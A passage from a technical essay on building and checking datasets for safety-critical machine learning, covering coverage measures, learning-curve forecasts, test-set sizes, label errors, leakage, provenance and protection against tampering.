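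Other studies give mixed evidence. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used combination coverage to choose test sets of handwritten digits that were hard for a model and training sets that made a model more robust. These results support the measure, but handwritten digits are much simpler than street scenes. According to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023), earlier research had found that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the dataset.

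Braat and colleagues tested whether coverage predicts the errors of a model that predicts vehicles' paths. They trained the model on data from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle, and scored it by multiplying its coverage in the Singapore data by one minus its complexity. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10, so the score accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in errors. The share of badly wrong predictions was higher for scenes with middling scores than for those with the lowest scores.

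This is weak support at best, though the nine patterns leave out traffic lights, signs and everything that happened before the moment in question, and the researchers suggest a richer description might work better. The score also mixes coverage with complexity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

The robot experiments described above provide the strongest evidence in favour. In the task with independent factors, for the same number of training tasks, a robot generally did better on a new combination if more of that combination's pairs had occurred in training. But those experiments concern training data, and the objection is mainly about test data.

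To test directly whether high coverage helps reveal faults, researchers would need to plant known faults in models and compare how many a high-coverage test set reveals with how many a random set of the same size reveals. Stefani and colleagues suggest adding planted faults to their method in future work. They cite a model from software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance changes the output. Putting a data point in every bin meets only the first condition.

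## Working out how much data is enough

Developers have to work out how large the training set and the test set should be. A training set is large enough if the finished model passes its tests. Estimating its size beforehand helps developers plan, for example by predicting whether another year of filming would reduce the error enough before they pay for it. A test set has to be large enough to support a claim about how rarely the model fails, so its size depends on that claim.

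### Fitting a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the number n of training examples. Many measured curves roughly follow a power law with a floor:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here a sets the scale, b sets how fast the error falls, and c is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Wrong labels, blurred images or too small a model can cause a floor. The part of the error above the floor is the reducible error. Halving it requires increasing n by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is about ten when b is 0.3. Halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

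*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes these slow curves to the number of rare situations. Suppose a model can handle any situation it has seen once. If there are K equally common situations, the share it has not seen after n examples is about e^(−n/K), so with 720 equally common combinations, 3,600 examples would leave only 0.7 per cent unseen. But if a few situations are common and a great many are rare, most new examples repeat the common ones, and the unseen share falls more slowly, as a power of n. Streets are more like the second case. Real models need more than one example of most things, but the explanation suggests looking for rare scenes instead of collecting more of everything. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a driving study in which adding rare scenarios worked better than sampling at random.

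To fit a curve, the developer trains the same kind of model on several subsets of a pilot set and measures each model's error on the same test set. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 12.00 per cent of test encounters after training on 1,000 encounters, 8.60 per cent after 4,000 and 6.36 per cent after 16,000. The error fell by 3.40 points and then by 2.24 points. The floor cancels out of these differences, so their ratio, 0.659, equals 4^(−b), and b is 0.3. The reducible error at 1,000 encounters is 3.40 / (1 − 0.659), or about 10 points, which leaves a floor of about 2 per cent. To reach a miss rate of 3 per cent, the developer must cut the reducible error from 10 points to 1. This requires 10^(1/0.3) times the original 1,000 encounters. That factor is about 2,150, so the developer needs over two million encounters.

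This forecast is sensitive to small changes in the results. If the third result had been 6.66 per cent, the floor would have been 4.1 per cent and no amount of data would have been enough. A third result of 6.06 per cent would have given a negative floor, which is impossible. With a test set of 6,600 encounters, chance alone typically shifts a result by 0.3 points. A developer should therefore use more than three sizes, repeat each with different random subsets, and leave the largest size out of the fit so the forecast can be checked against it.

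### Recent curves from driving, robotics and X-rays

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues, mainly at the chip maker NVIDIA, tested whether results from smaller datasets could predict how much data a model needs. They trained a model to plan a car's path from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. In regions absent from the training data, they measured the distance between the model's planned position three seconds ahead and where the human driver had gone. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours underestimated the data needed, predicting that 4,793 hours would give the accuracy they had reached with 8,192. It also underestimated the data needed for turns, at 2,789 hours, but overestimated it for lane changes, at 10,000.

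Forecasts for a dataset four times the size of the largest one fitted were therefore wrong by a factor of up to three. Lin and colleagues' estimate that their robot needs 1,191 environments deserves much less confidence, because it extrapolates to 37 times the number they had tried.

Using all their results, Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3 per cent 29,000 and 5 per cent 273,000. The rise is steep because the error is approaching a floor. On their fitted curve, more data of the same kind could remove only about 6.6 per cent of the error that remains at 8,192 hours, so it could never bring a 7 per cent improvement. But the floor also depends on the model. A larger image network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

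Precision can matter as much as the amount of data. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole and varied the clearance from 10 to 4 millimetres. The table compares their curves with the driving curve and with a robot pre-training curve from Shi and colleagues, in which the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.58 as the number of demonstrations increased from 100,000 to a million.

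| Error measured | Exponent b | Growth in data to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion failures, 10 mm clearance (Xu and colleagues) | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| Planned position of a car (Naumann and colleagues) | 0.40 | 6 times |
| Peg insertion failures, 4 mm clearance (Xu and colleagues) | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Shortfall from a perfect score after pre-training (Shi and colleagues) | about 0.1 | about 1,000 times |

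The peg results imply that a 90 per cent success rate would take two or three thousand demonstrations with the wide clearance and about 25 million with the narrow one. These figures assume that the published fits use base-2 logarithms, which makes the paper's two sets of parameters agree. The 25 million figure is far beyond the dataset sizes of 200 to 2,000 that Xu and colleagues mention, so it is only a sign that more demonstrations are the wrong remedy. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist made finer clearances achievable. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, notes that controlled studies of such curves in robotics remain rare.

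In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) tested whether about 50 labelled cases of a disease are enough to forecast a chest X-ray model's performance. They taught four pretrained image networks to recognise 21 findings, using 5 to 50 positive cases and five times as many negative ones. They repeated every run ten times, fitted a curve to the AUC and calculated how many positive cases would give an AUC of 0.90. For pulmonary fibrosis, the estimate was 8 positive cases with the best network and 2,545 with an ordinary one. For a broken collarbone, it was over a million with three of the four networks.

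A small pilot may well show which network learns fastest, but its estimate of how many cases are needed is much less certain. Nechaev and colleagues conclude that the early part of the learning curve reliably predicts final performance, though their own results give some reason to doubt this. For atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), one network's curve predicted an AUC of 0.90 with 67 cases, but the measured AUC with all available cases was 0.81. The full set almost certainly had more than 67 cases, because atelectasis is one of the most common findings on chest X-rays.

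### What a fitted curve cannot foresee

The formula assumes that more data always helps, by steadily smaller amounts. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested this on 265 tabular datasets and found significant departures in about 14 per cent of learning curves. In some, the error rose to a peak before falling again. In others, it rose and never recovered, or dropped suddenly. The share of such curves was 1.5 per cent for decision trees and 28 per cent for a simple neural network. The rate for images may differ, but a pilot cannot reveal a peak or sudden drop that occurs with more data than it used. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also reports that forecasts from pilot data vary in accuracy.

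The curve's predictions also hold only if later data resemble the pilot, so a pilot from one sunny city provides no information about snow. An average curve can hide slow progress on rare tasks. In the NVIDIA data, 92 per cent of the examples showed a car keeping its lane, so the overall curve mostly describes lane keeping. The developer should fit a separate curve for each dangerous condition that has enough data.

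More training data may reduce a model's error without making the whole system safer. Naumann and colleagues put their models in control of a simulated car in two motorway scenarios. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about a kilometre after 256 hours of training data, although the planning error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. A car that drifts towards the verge meets situations that the human drivers in its training data avoided.

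The self-driving company Waymo found a closer match between training error and driving performance. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with training on 447,000 hours of driving, results in simulated driving improved as training error fell. The two studies used different models, simulators and amounts of data, so comparing them doesn't show why results levelled off in only one. A developer has to check whether lower training error leads to better driving in its own system.

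### Whether robustness needs more data

The claim that robust models need more data than accurate ones goes back to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). They studied adversarial robustness, the ability to give the right answer even if an opponent changes each input value by up to a small amount ε. In their mathematical example, each input has d values scattered around one of two opposite centres. Each value is a weak clue to the class, but a model that adds up many of them is right 99 per cent of the time, even if it has learned from a single example.

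An opponent can shift every value in an input slightly in the wrong direction, so a robust model has to learn much more precisely how each value relates to the correct answer. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, whichever learning algorithm the developer uses, this takes a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d, where ε is the largest shift allowed per value and d is the number of values in each input. For a fixed ε, inputs with a hundred times as many values need about ten times as many examples.

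They also found an exception. When the values were nearly black or white, rounding each one removed the opponent's changes, so no extra data was needed. The size of the gap therefore depends on the data. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later work, reports the same. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a network trained to resist attacks correctly classified its training images under attack, but only 47 per cent of the test images.

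In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a more extreme example, in which the data needed for robustness grow exponentially with d although ordinary accuracy is easy to reach. On CIFAR-10, they found that doubling the training data added about 5 percentage points to the share of test images for which they could guarantee a correct answer under small changes. One of their networks reached 62 per cent. If each doubling kept adding 5 points, reaching 92 per cent would take six more doublings, or 64 times the data, and they expect smaller gains as the data grow.

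These results concern deliberate attacks, while a car mostly has to cope with rain and glare. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing models on a wider range of changes, including blur, overlaid patterns and artistic styles. The share of images that the changes caused a model to misclassify was about 3 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. On their fitted line, this share falls from 36 per cent at 1.2 million training images to 23 per cent at 22 billion.

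A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 13 points. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and two models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust. The models differed in many ways, and those trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also had to include both the number and the quality of generated training images in its formulas for robustness.

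There is good evidence that robustness often requires more data, but a developer can't use it to calculate how much more is needed for fog. The developer can instead measure errors on degraded images and fit a separate curve to those errors.

### How many test cases without a failure

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases. The probability that it passes n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the team needs a test that a model with failure rate p would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives

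n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) cases with no failures, which rounds up to 2,995. For a small failure rate p, the number is about 3/p. Allowing one failure raises the number from 2,995 to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,290. These figures hold only if the team decided in advance how many failures to allow, because otherwise it could keep adding cases until the result looked good.

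This formula gives the N that an earlier section left unspecified in the requirement for rain at night. If the car may miss at most 1 per cent of encounters, N is 299. Each of the 24 combinations of posture, clothing and street lighting needs 299 encounters, for a total of 7,176. If the car may miss at most 0.1 per cent, the total is 71,880.

Requiring a failure rate of no more than 0.1 per cent for each of the detector's 720 combinations takes 720 × 2,995, or 2,156,400, cases. That gives 95 per cent confidence in each combination separately, but not in all of them together. If every combination had a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about 36 of the 720 would pass by chance. Having 95 per cent confidence in all of them together would take about 9,570 cases each, or 6.9 million in total.

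Models that meet the requirement can also fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 2,995 cases without a failure. At 0.01 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. To be likely to pass, a developer therefore needs either a model with a failure rate far below the permitted rate or a larger test that allows some failures.

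Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse takes

−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, and at the human rate those would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

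The figure applies to proving safety by test driving alone, not to training, though people sometimes mistake it for the amount of data a self-driving car needs. It holds only if the miles are independent and the car stays the same, so strictly the count starts again after every software update that could affect safety.

### Cases that resemble one another

The formula counts independent cases, so it does not apply directly to successive video frames. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

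effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames from each drive, and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames from the same drive. With 100,000 frames from 100 drives and a correlation of 0.1, this is

100,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 991

If none of the frames contained a failure, a team that treated them as independent would claim a failure rate below 0.003 per cent. With 991 effective cases, it could claim only a rate below about 0.3 per cent. Filming more frames on the same drives hardly helps, because the number of effective cases cannot exceed 100/0.1, or 1,000. The same number of frames from 1,000 drives would give about 9,170 effective cases.

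The formula is approximate because neighbouring frames are more alike than frames ten minutes apart. The correlation, ρ, is also hard to estimate, because a test without failures cannot show whether failures cluster. The team has to estimate it from earlier versions that did fail. Counting encounters is simpler, as in the requirement for rain at night, but encounters on the same street or with the same volunteer may still be related.

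The size of a dataset depends heavily on what is counted. Baniodeh and colleagues report that Waymo's training data contain 541 million examples, cut from 59.8 million half-minute recordings. Each example lasts 16 seconds and starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so consecutive examples overlap by 14.5 seconds. This is sensible for training, but as test evidence the examples would be worth far fewer than 541 million independent cases.

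### The cost of rare conditions

If a condition occurs in one of every 10,000 samples, collecting 300 examples of it takes about 3 million ordinary samples. Because the number of examples varies by chance, a team that wants to be 95 per cent sure of getting 300 should plan for 3.3 million samples. Even then, 300 examples are only enough to support a claim that the model's error rate in that condition is below about 1 per cent. Supporting a claim of 0.1 per cent takes about 30 million samples.

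Combinations of driving conditions quickly become rare. In the NVIDIA data, 9 per cent of the driving took place at night and 5 per cent on snow or ice. If the two were independent, the 8,192 hours would include about 37 hours of snow or ice at night, spread over more than ten countries and every kind of road. Developers therefore send crews out when snow falls, stage scenes or use simulation.

### From a system target to a model's error rate

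The calculations so far took the permitted failure rate as given. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor and permits one per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.

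The model doesn't have to find the sign in every image. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least six, so it fails if the model misses seven or more. If misses are independent and each has probability q, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = sum over k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A target of one failure in 5,000 therefore becomes a permitted miss rate of one image in ten.

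The permitted miss rate depends on the confirmation rule. Requiring seven detections would lower it to between 8 and 9 per cent, while requiring five would raise it to between 17 and 18 per cent but probably cause more false alarms. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

For the size of the test set, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to lie from the true one, whatever the distribution of the data:

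n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted difference and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, to leave a safety margin. With δ = 0.001, the inequality gives 26,393 independent images. This is a conservative figure, as a normal approximation for a miss rate of 10 per cent would give about 6,800.

The weak point is the assumption that the model's errors are independent. The 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same place, and Pai concedes that the model's responses to them are related. He argues that the team can still use the assumption to set the requirement, because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, but cannot use it to verify the system. He is right about verification, but his argument about setting the requirement is too reassuring. Suppose that 1 per cent of signs are so dirty that the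 model misses them in all 12 images, and that it misses 9.1 per cent of images of the other signs. The overall miss rate is 10 per cent, so the model meets its requirement, but the system fails on at least 1 per cent of signs, which is 50 times the target.

The per-image requirement is therefore useful for development but does not show that the system is safe. To show that directly, the team would have to test whole approaches to a sign. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes 14,978 independent approaches without a failure.

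### Ways to need fewer cases

Few projects can collect millions of independent test cases. Several methods reduce the number needed, but each relies on an extra assumption, which the team should record and test where it can.

Ranking combinations by risk usually gives the largest reduction in the number of cases needed. The developer of the pedestrian detector could demand a failure rate below 0.1 per cent for the 24 combinations of heavy rain at night, and below 5 per cent for the other 696. The first group needs 71,880 cases and the second needs 41,064, or 59 per combination. The total is about 5 per cent of the original two million. This assumes that the ranking is right and that a 5 per cent failure rate is tolerable in the other conditions. Dry daylight may need a strict limit too, because it is much more common than rain at night and even a low failure rate could cause more accidents.

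Prior evidence can replace some new cases. A team can rerun recorded test cases with a new model, but it can't repeat the miles that an earlier version drove, so it has to decide how much those miles count. Suppose a company needs 275 million failure-free miles and its previous version drove 100 million. If it counts each of those as half a mile, it needs 225 million more. This discount is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and retraining can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. If a team reruns recorded cases and adjusts the model after every failure, its test set gradually becomes validation data.

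A more frequent event can stand in for a rare one. In the RAND figures, American drivers were involved in about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car causes no more injuries takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Applying that result to deaths assumes that the car's accidents are no more likely to be fatal than human drivers' accidents. That assumption would be false for a car that avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian when travelling fast.

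Backup systems can reduce the number of test cases needed the most. If the car may miss a pedestrian in at most one encounter in a million, a camera alone would need nearly three million test cases without a failure. If a radar can also trigger the brakes, the camera and radar could each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, because 0.001 × 0.001 is one in a million, and 2,995 cases without a failure would be enough for each. Pai notes that a design with a single channel, like the taxiing example, needs stricter targets for its parts than one with redundancy.

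The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. If the radar also misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both fail in one encounter in 10,000, which is a hundred times the target. Heavy rain can weaken both sensors, and a person partly hidden behind a parked van may be hard for either to detect. The team therefore has to test the two together, particularly in the conditions where the camera fails. If the radar detected the pedestrian in all 300 encounters where the camera failed to, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the radar misses less than 1 per cent of such cases. Combined with a camera miss rate of 0.1 per cent, that supports a claim of about one missed pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, still ten times the target.

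## Checking labels, independence and origin

A dataset can contain every required combination of conditions, in the required numbers, and still give a false test result if its labels are wrong. Suppose recordings of heavy rain at night contain 3,025 encounters with pedestrians. The labellers overlook 30 of the pedestrians, and the detector detects the other 2,995. By the formula in the previous section, the developer can claim a miss rate below 0.1 per cent. But if the detector also missed five of the 30 pedestrians whom the labellers overlooked, the test did not count those misses, and the actual miss rate in these recordings was 5 out of 3,025, or 0.17 per cent.

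The result would also be misleading if the model had trained on the same streets, if the camera had lost its worst frames, or if somebody had altered the files. A sensible order is to check labels first, then duplicates, leakage, missing records, provenance and tampering.

### How often labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a model's confident predictions, and paid online workers reviewed them. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, and about 6 per cent were wrong for the ImageNet photographs. These are minimum figures, because nobody reviewed the examples that the algorithm had not flagged.

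Later audits have found similar rates. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from a standard exam for language models and estimated that 6.49 per cent contained an error. The share was 57 per cent among the virology questions they checked, so an exam with a low overall error rate can still include a subject in which most of the answers are unreliable.

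Labels are often missing in driving data. In 2020, Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow checked 15,000 images from a public self-driving dataset by hand and found problems in 4,986 of them, including hundreds of pedestrians without labels.

All these rates are far above the 0.1 per cent failure rate that the developer wants to demonstrate. Errors in test labels can also make a model look worse than it is, when a correct answer is counted as a failure. But a team normally reviews the failures that a test records, so it will find and correct many of those errors. It has no similar reason to review the passes, so the corrected score tends to be too favourable.

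### Mistakes and ambiguity

To find out how reliable the labels are, a team can ask two people to label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. This is called double annotation. Suppose two people look at 1,000 small sections of night images and decide whether each one shows a pedestrian:

| | Second person: pedestrian | Second person: no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| First person: pedestrian | 40 | 30 |
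| First person: no pedestrian | 30 | 900 |

They agree on 940 of the 1,000, or 94 per cent. That sounds high, but most of the sections are empty and two people would often agree on those by chance. Each of them answered "pedestrian" 7 per cent of the time, so random answers in the same proportions would agree in

0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87

of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two people achieved:

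κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, 0.54 is "moderate". But kappa depends on how common each answer is. If both people had answered "pedestrian" half the time, the same 94 per cent agreement would have given 0.88. A team should therefore report the table as well as the statistic. Here, at least one person saw a pedestrian in 100 sections, but both did in only 40 of them.

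The statistic does not show why people disagree. For each of the 60 disputed sections, a third person can check the full image, the frames before and after it, and readings from other sensors. If the full image plainly shows a pedestrian, one of the first two people made a mistake, and the team should correct the label. If careful people still disagree about the image, it is ambiguous. Later frames may show that the dark shape was a person, but that does not make the original image clearer. Similarly, a biopsy can confirm that a faint shadow on a scan was a tumour even though two good radiologists could not have told from the scan alone.

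Many disagreements between labellers come from unclear instructions. One labeller may count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian while another counts them as a cyclist. Resolving these cases requires a clearer rule rather than more training in spotting people.

Deleting ambiguous images would make the test easier than driving on real streets. It is better to keep them, record each labeller's answer, and report the model's results on them separately. If other evidence shows that a person was there, the car needed to brake even though the image was ambiguous.

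Double annotation catches errors only if the two annotators make different mistakes. Many teams now have people correct labels drawn by a model. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, report that one such tool reduces manual work by up to about a third with nearly the same accuracy. They also warn that errors in automatic labels are unpredictable, which makes reviewing them slow. If the tool overlooks a person in dark clothing, two annotators who start from its output may both miss that person. Annotators should therefore label at least part of the sample from scratch. For the most dangerous conditions, the team can stage crossings and count the people who walk across.

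Another way to measure label quality is to compare the labels with an expert's. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards organisation, gives an example with ten boxes drawn around road users. A box is correct if it has the right class label and its overlap with the expert's box is at least 0.9. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Two boxes are labelled as the wrong kind of vehicle and a third, around a pedestrian, has an overlap of 0.88, so the score is 70 per cent.

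This rule can conflict with a requirement based on a hazard. Under the earlier requirement for pedestrian crossings, boxes may be up to 10 per cent too large in any dimension but must not leave out any part of the person. A box that is 10 per cent too wide and 10 per cent too tall has an overlap of 1/(1.1 × 1.1) = 0.83 and fails ETSI's rule, whereas a box that cuts off the bottom tenth of a pedestrian has an overlap of 0.9 and passes. The score also counts only boxes that somebody drew, so it misses the error in the rain-at-night example. The expert has to search the whole image to find overlooked pedestrians.

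### Duplicates

Duplicates in the training data give some cases extra weight, and duplicates in the test data cause the same evidence to be counted twice. A program can easily find records that match exactly, but it may be unclear whether they are true duplicates. ETSI tried its metrics on a dataset of 32,561 records from the 1994 US census and found 24 pairs that matched in every column. The records have no identifiers, so nobody can tell whether a pair is one person entered twice or two people with the same answers.

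Near-copies require another method, such as perceptual hashing, in which a program computes a short code from a shrunken version of each image, so that similar images get similar codes. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Data Quality Evaluation Tool* uses image hashes to detect duplicates. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study that used perceptual hashes to look for images shared between the training and test sets of two driving datasets.

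Hashes will detect a frame saved twice at different sizes, but they will probably not link two views of the same street from opposite directions, or the same volunteer on two streets. Finding those links requires records of places and people.

### When the model has seen the test

Training and test data are independent if they share no sources or near-copies, and any such overlap is called leakage. The most common cause is a random split of related examples. If a developer randomly puts each video frame into the training set with probability 0.8 or the test set with probability 0.2, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent of test frames have an almost identical frame in the training set, a fraction of a second away.

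A model can then score well by remembering. If it errs on 2 per cent of frames with a close neighbour in the training set and on 12 per cent of new scenes, the test will report

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 12% = 2.4%

although the error rate on new streets is 12 per cent.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect with brain scans in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*. Each scan consists of many slices, and some earlier studies had split the slices at random, so slices from one person's brain ended up in both the training and test data. In one experiment, the researchers gave people random diagnoses, which left no real link between scans and diagnoses for a network to learn. With slices split at random, the network still reached an accuracy of about 96 per cent, because it had learned to recognise individual people's brains.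 When the researchers kept all of a person's slices in the same set, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. With real diagnoses, splitting by slice inflated accuracy by 29 to 55 percentage points on four datasets.

Keeping each drive on one side of the split may not prevent leakage in driving data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined models that map lanes and kerbs from camera images. In nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, more than 80 per cent of the validation and test samples lay within five metres of a training sample, because the cars had driven the same roads repeatedly. When the researchers separated the sets by location, some methods lost more than 45 points on a 100-point scale. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the study also found that earlier conclusions about which model designs work best may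 be misleading. Leakage can therefore lead a team to choose the wrong design as well as overstate its performance.

Having the same streets in the training and test data probably matters less for a pedestrian detector than for a model that draws maps, since pedestrians move, unlike kerbs. But the detector could still learn that a dark shape on a familiar corner is a bin. The developer can measure the effect by testing the same model on familiar and unfamiliar streets.

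A split between training and test data has to account for everything that examples share. Suppose volunteer 1 crosses streets A and B, and volunteer 2 crosses streets B and C. All three streets have to go on the same side of the split, because volunteer 1 links A to B and volunteer 2 links B to C. If twenty volunteers all walk through the same few streets, every recording is linked to every other and no clean split exists. The developer therefore has to reserve some people and places for the test set before filming starts.

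Splitting data by person requires an identifier for each person, which anonymisation may remove. A hospital can replace each name with a code that stays the same across all of that patient's scans. If it gives every scan a new code, nobody can check whether the same patient appears in both the training and test data.

Leakage can occur even when the training and test sets share no records. If a developer makes ten altered copies of each image before dividing the data, copies of the same image will end up in both sets. Leakage also occurs when a model receives information that would not be available in use. A model meant to warn of sepsis might take antibiotic prescriptions as an input, but doctors often write these because they already suspect an infection. Someone who knows the ward has to catch this, because a program can't detect that the prescription comes too late to be useful.

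### Missing records

ETSI measures "completeness" as the share of required values that are not missing, which is different from coverage. In the census data, 4,262 of 455,854 values were missing, so the score was 99.1 per cent. But the missing values were all in three columns, and 5.6 per cent of people had no recorded occupation. The dataset marks missing values with a question mark, so a program that looked only for empty cells would have reported 100 per cent.

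The reason values are missing also matters. A blank can be valid, such as the occupation of someone who has never worked. If values are missing by accident and at random, the main effect is a smaller dataset. But if the pedestrian detector's camera drops frames when it gets very cold, the missing frames will come mostly from winter nights, so the developer should count lost frames separately for each condition.

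When a whole record is missing, it leaves no empty cell. ETSI looked for such gaps in a simulated NASA dataset of aircraft engines by checking that one engine's cycles ran from 1 to 192 without a break. The same check works for frame numbers. It will not find patients who were too ill to have a scan, because nobody gave them a number. Finding them requires comparing the dataset with a separate list, such as the hospital's admissions.

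### Provenance

Good provenance records let the team find every image from a camera with a faulty lens, or every label by someone who misunderstood the instructions. For each item, the team needs to know at least who recorded it, where, when and with what device, who labelled it under which version of the instructions, and what processing followed. (A later section covers document formats for this.)

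ETSI has two metrics for these records, lineage and traceability, and both measure the share of important data elements with a fully documented history. That documentation can still be false. For example, a supplier may fill in "Lyon" for every image because the form requires a city. To check, an auditor can pick items at random and ask for the original recording of each one. If 59 items all match their records, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are wrong.

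Unclear units are one reason to check records carefully. For one temperature sensor in the engine data, ETSI gives a normal range of 640 to 645 degrees Celsius in one place and 640 to 645 degrees Rankine, an older engineering scale, in another. 640 degrees Rankine is only about 82 degrees Celsius. The readings pass the range check on either scale, but an engineer would see at once that both units cannot be right. ETSI scored the dataset's traceability at 75 per cent because the units of some sensors were unclear.

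### Tampering

A larger dataset does not by itself weaken the effect of manipulated records, as Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found for language models in October 2025. Random checks are also unlikely to find a few manipulated records among many. If 100 records in a million are manipulated, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Protection therefore depends mainly on controlling where data come from and who can change them.

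Source control means accepting data only from known suppliers, recording who supplied each item, and limiting who can add, relabel or delete items. One person should propose a change and another approve it. If the team later distrusts a supplier, it can remove that supplier's items and retrain the model. The team can also compare suppliers and have its own staff relabel a sample from each. A supplier whose labels differ from the others' may have misunderstood the task, but the team should investigate before using the data.

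Integrity checks detect changes made after a file arrives. On arrival, a program computes the file's cryptographic hash, a code that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. (A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same after small edits.) The team signs the list of hashes, stores it where the people who edit the data cannot change it, and recomputes every hash before training and testing. The labels and the lists that assign items to the training and test sets need the same protection, because editing them could do as much harm as altering the images. The check also matters for datasets that consist of web addresses, since the images at those addresses can change after review.

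A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the team received it. It does not protect against a supplier who manipulated the file beforehand, so the team also needs controls on the source.

### Three catalogues of checks

Germany's BSI published a catalogue called QUAIDAL in 2025 to help developers meet the data requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it defines ten criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, and links them to 143 metrics and methods. BSI released it as a draft for comment and also provided a machine-readable version. The catalogue focuses mainly on documentation and data management, but also emphasizes resistance to manipulation.

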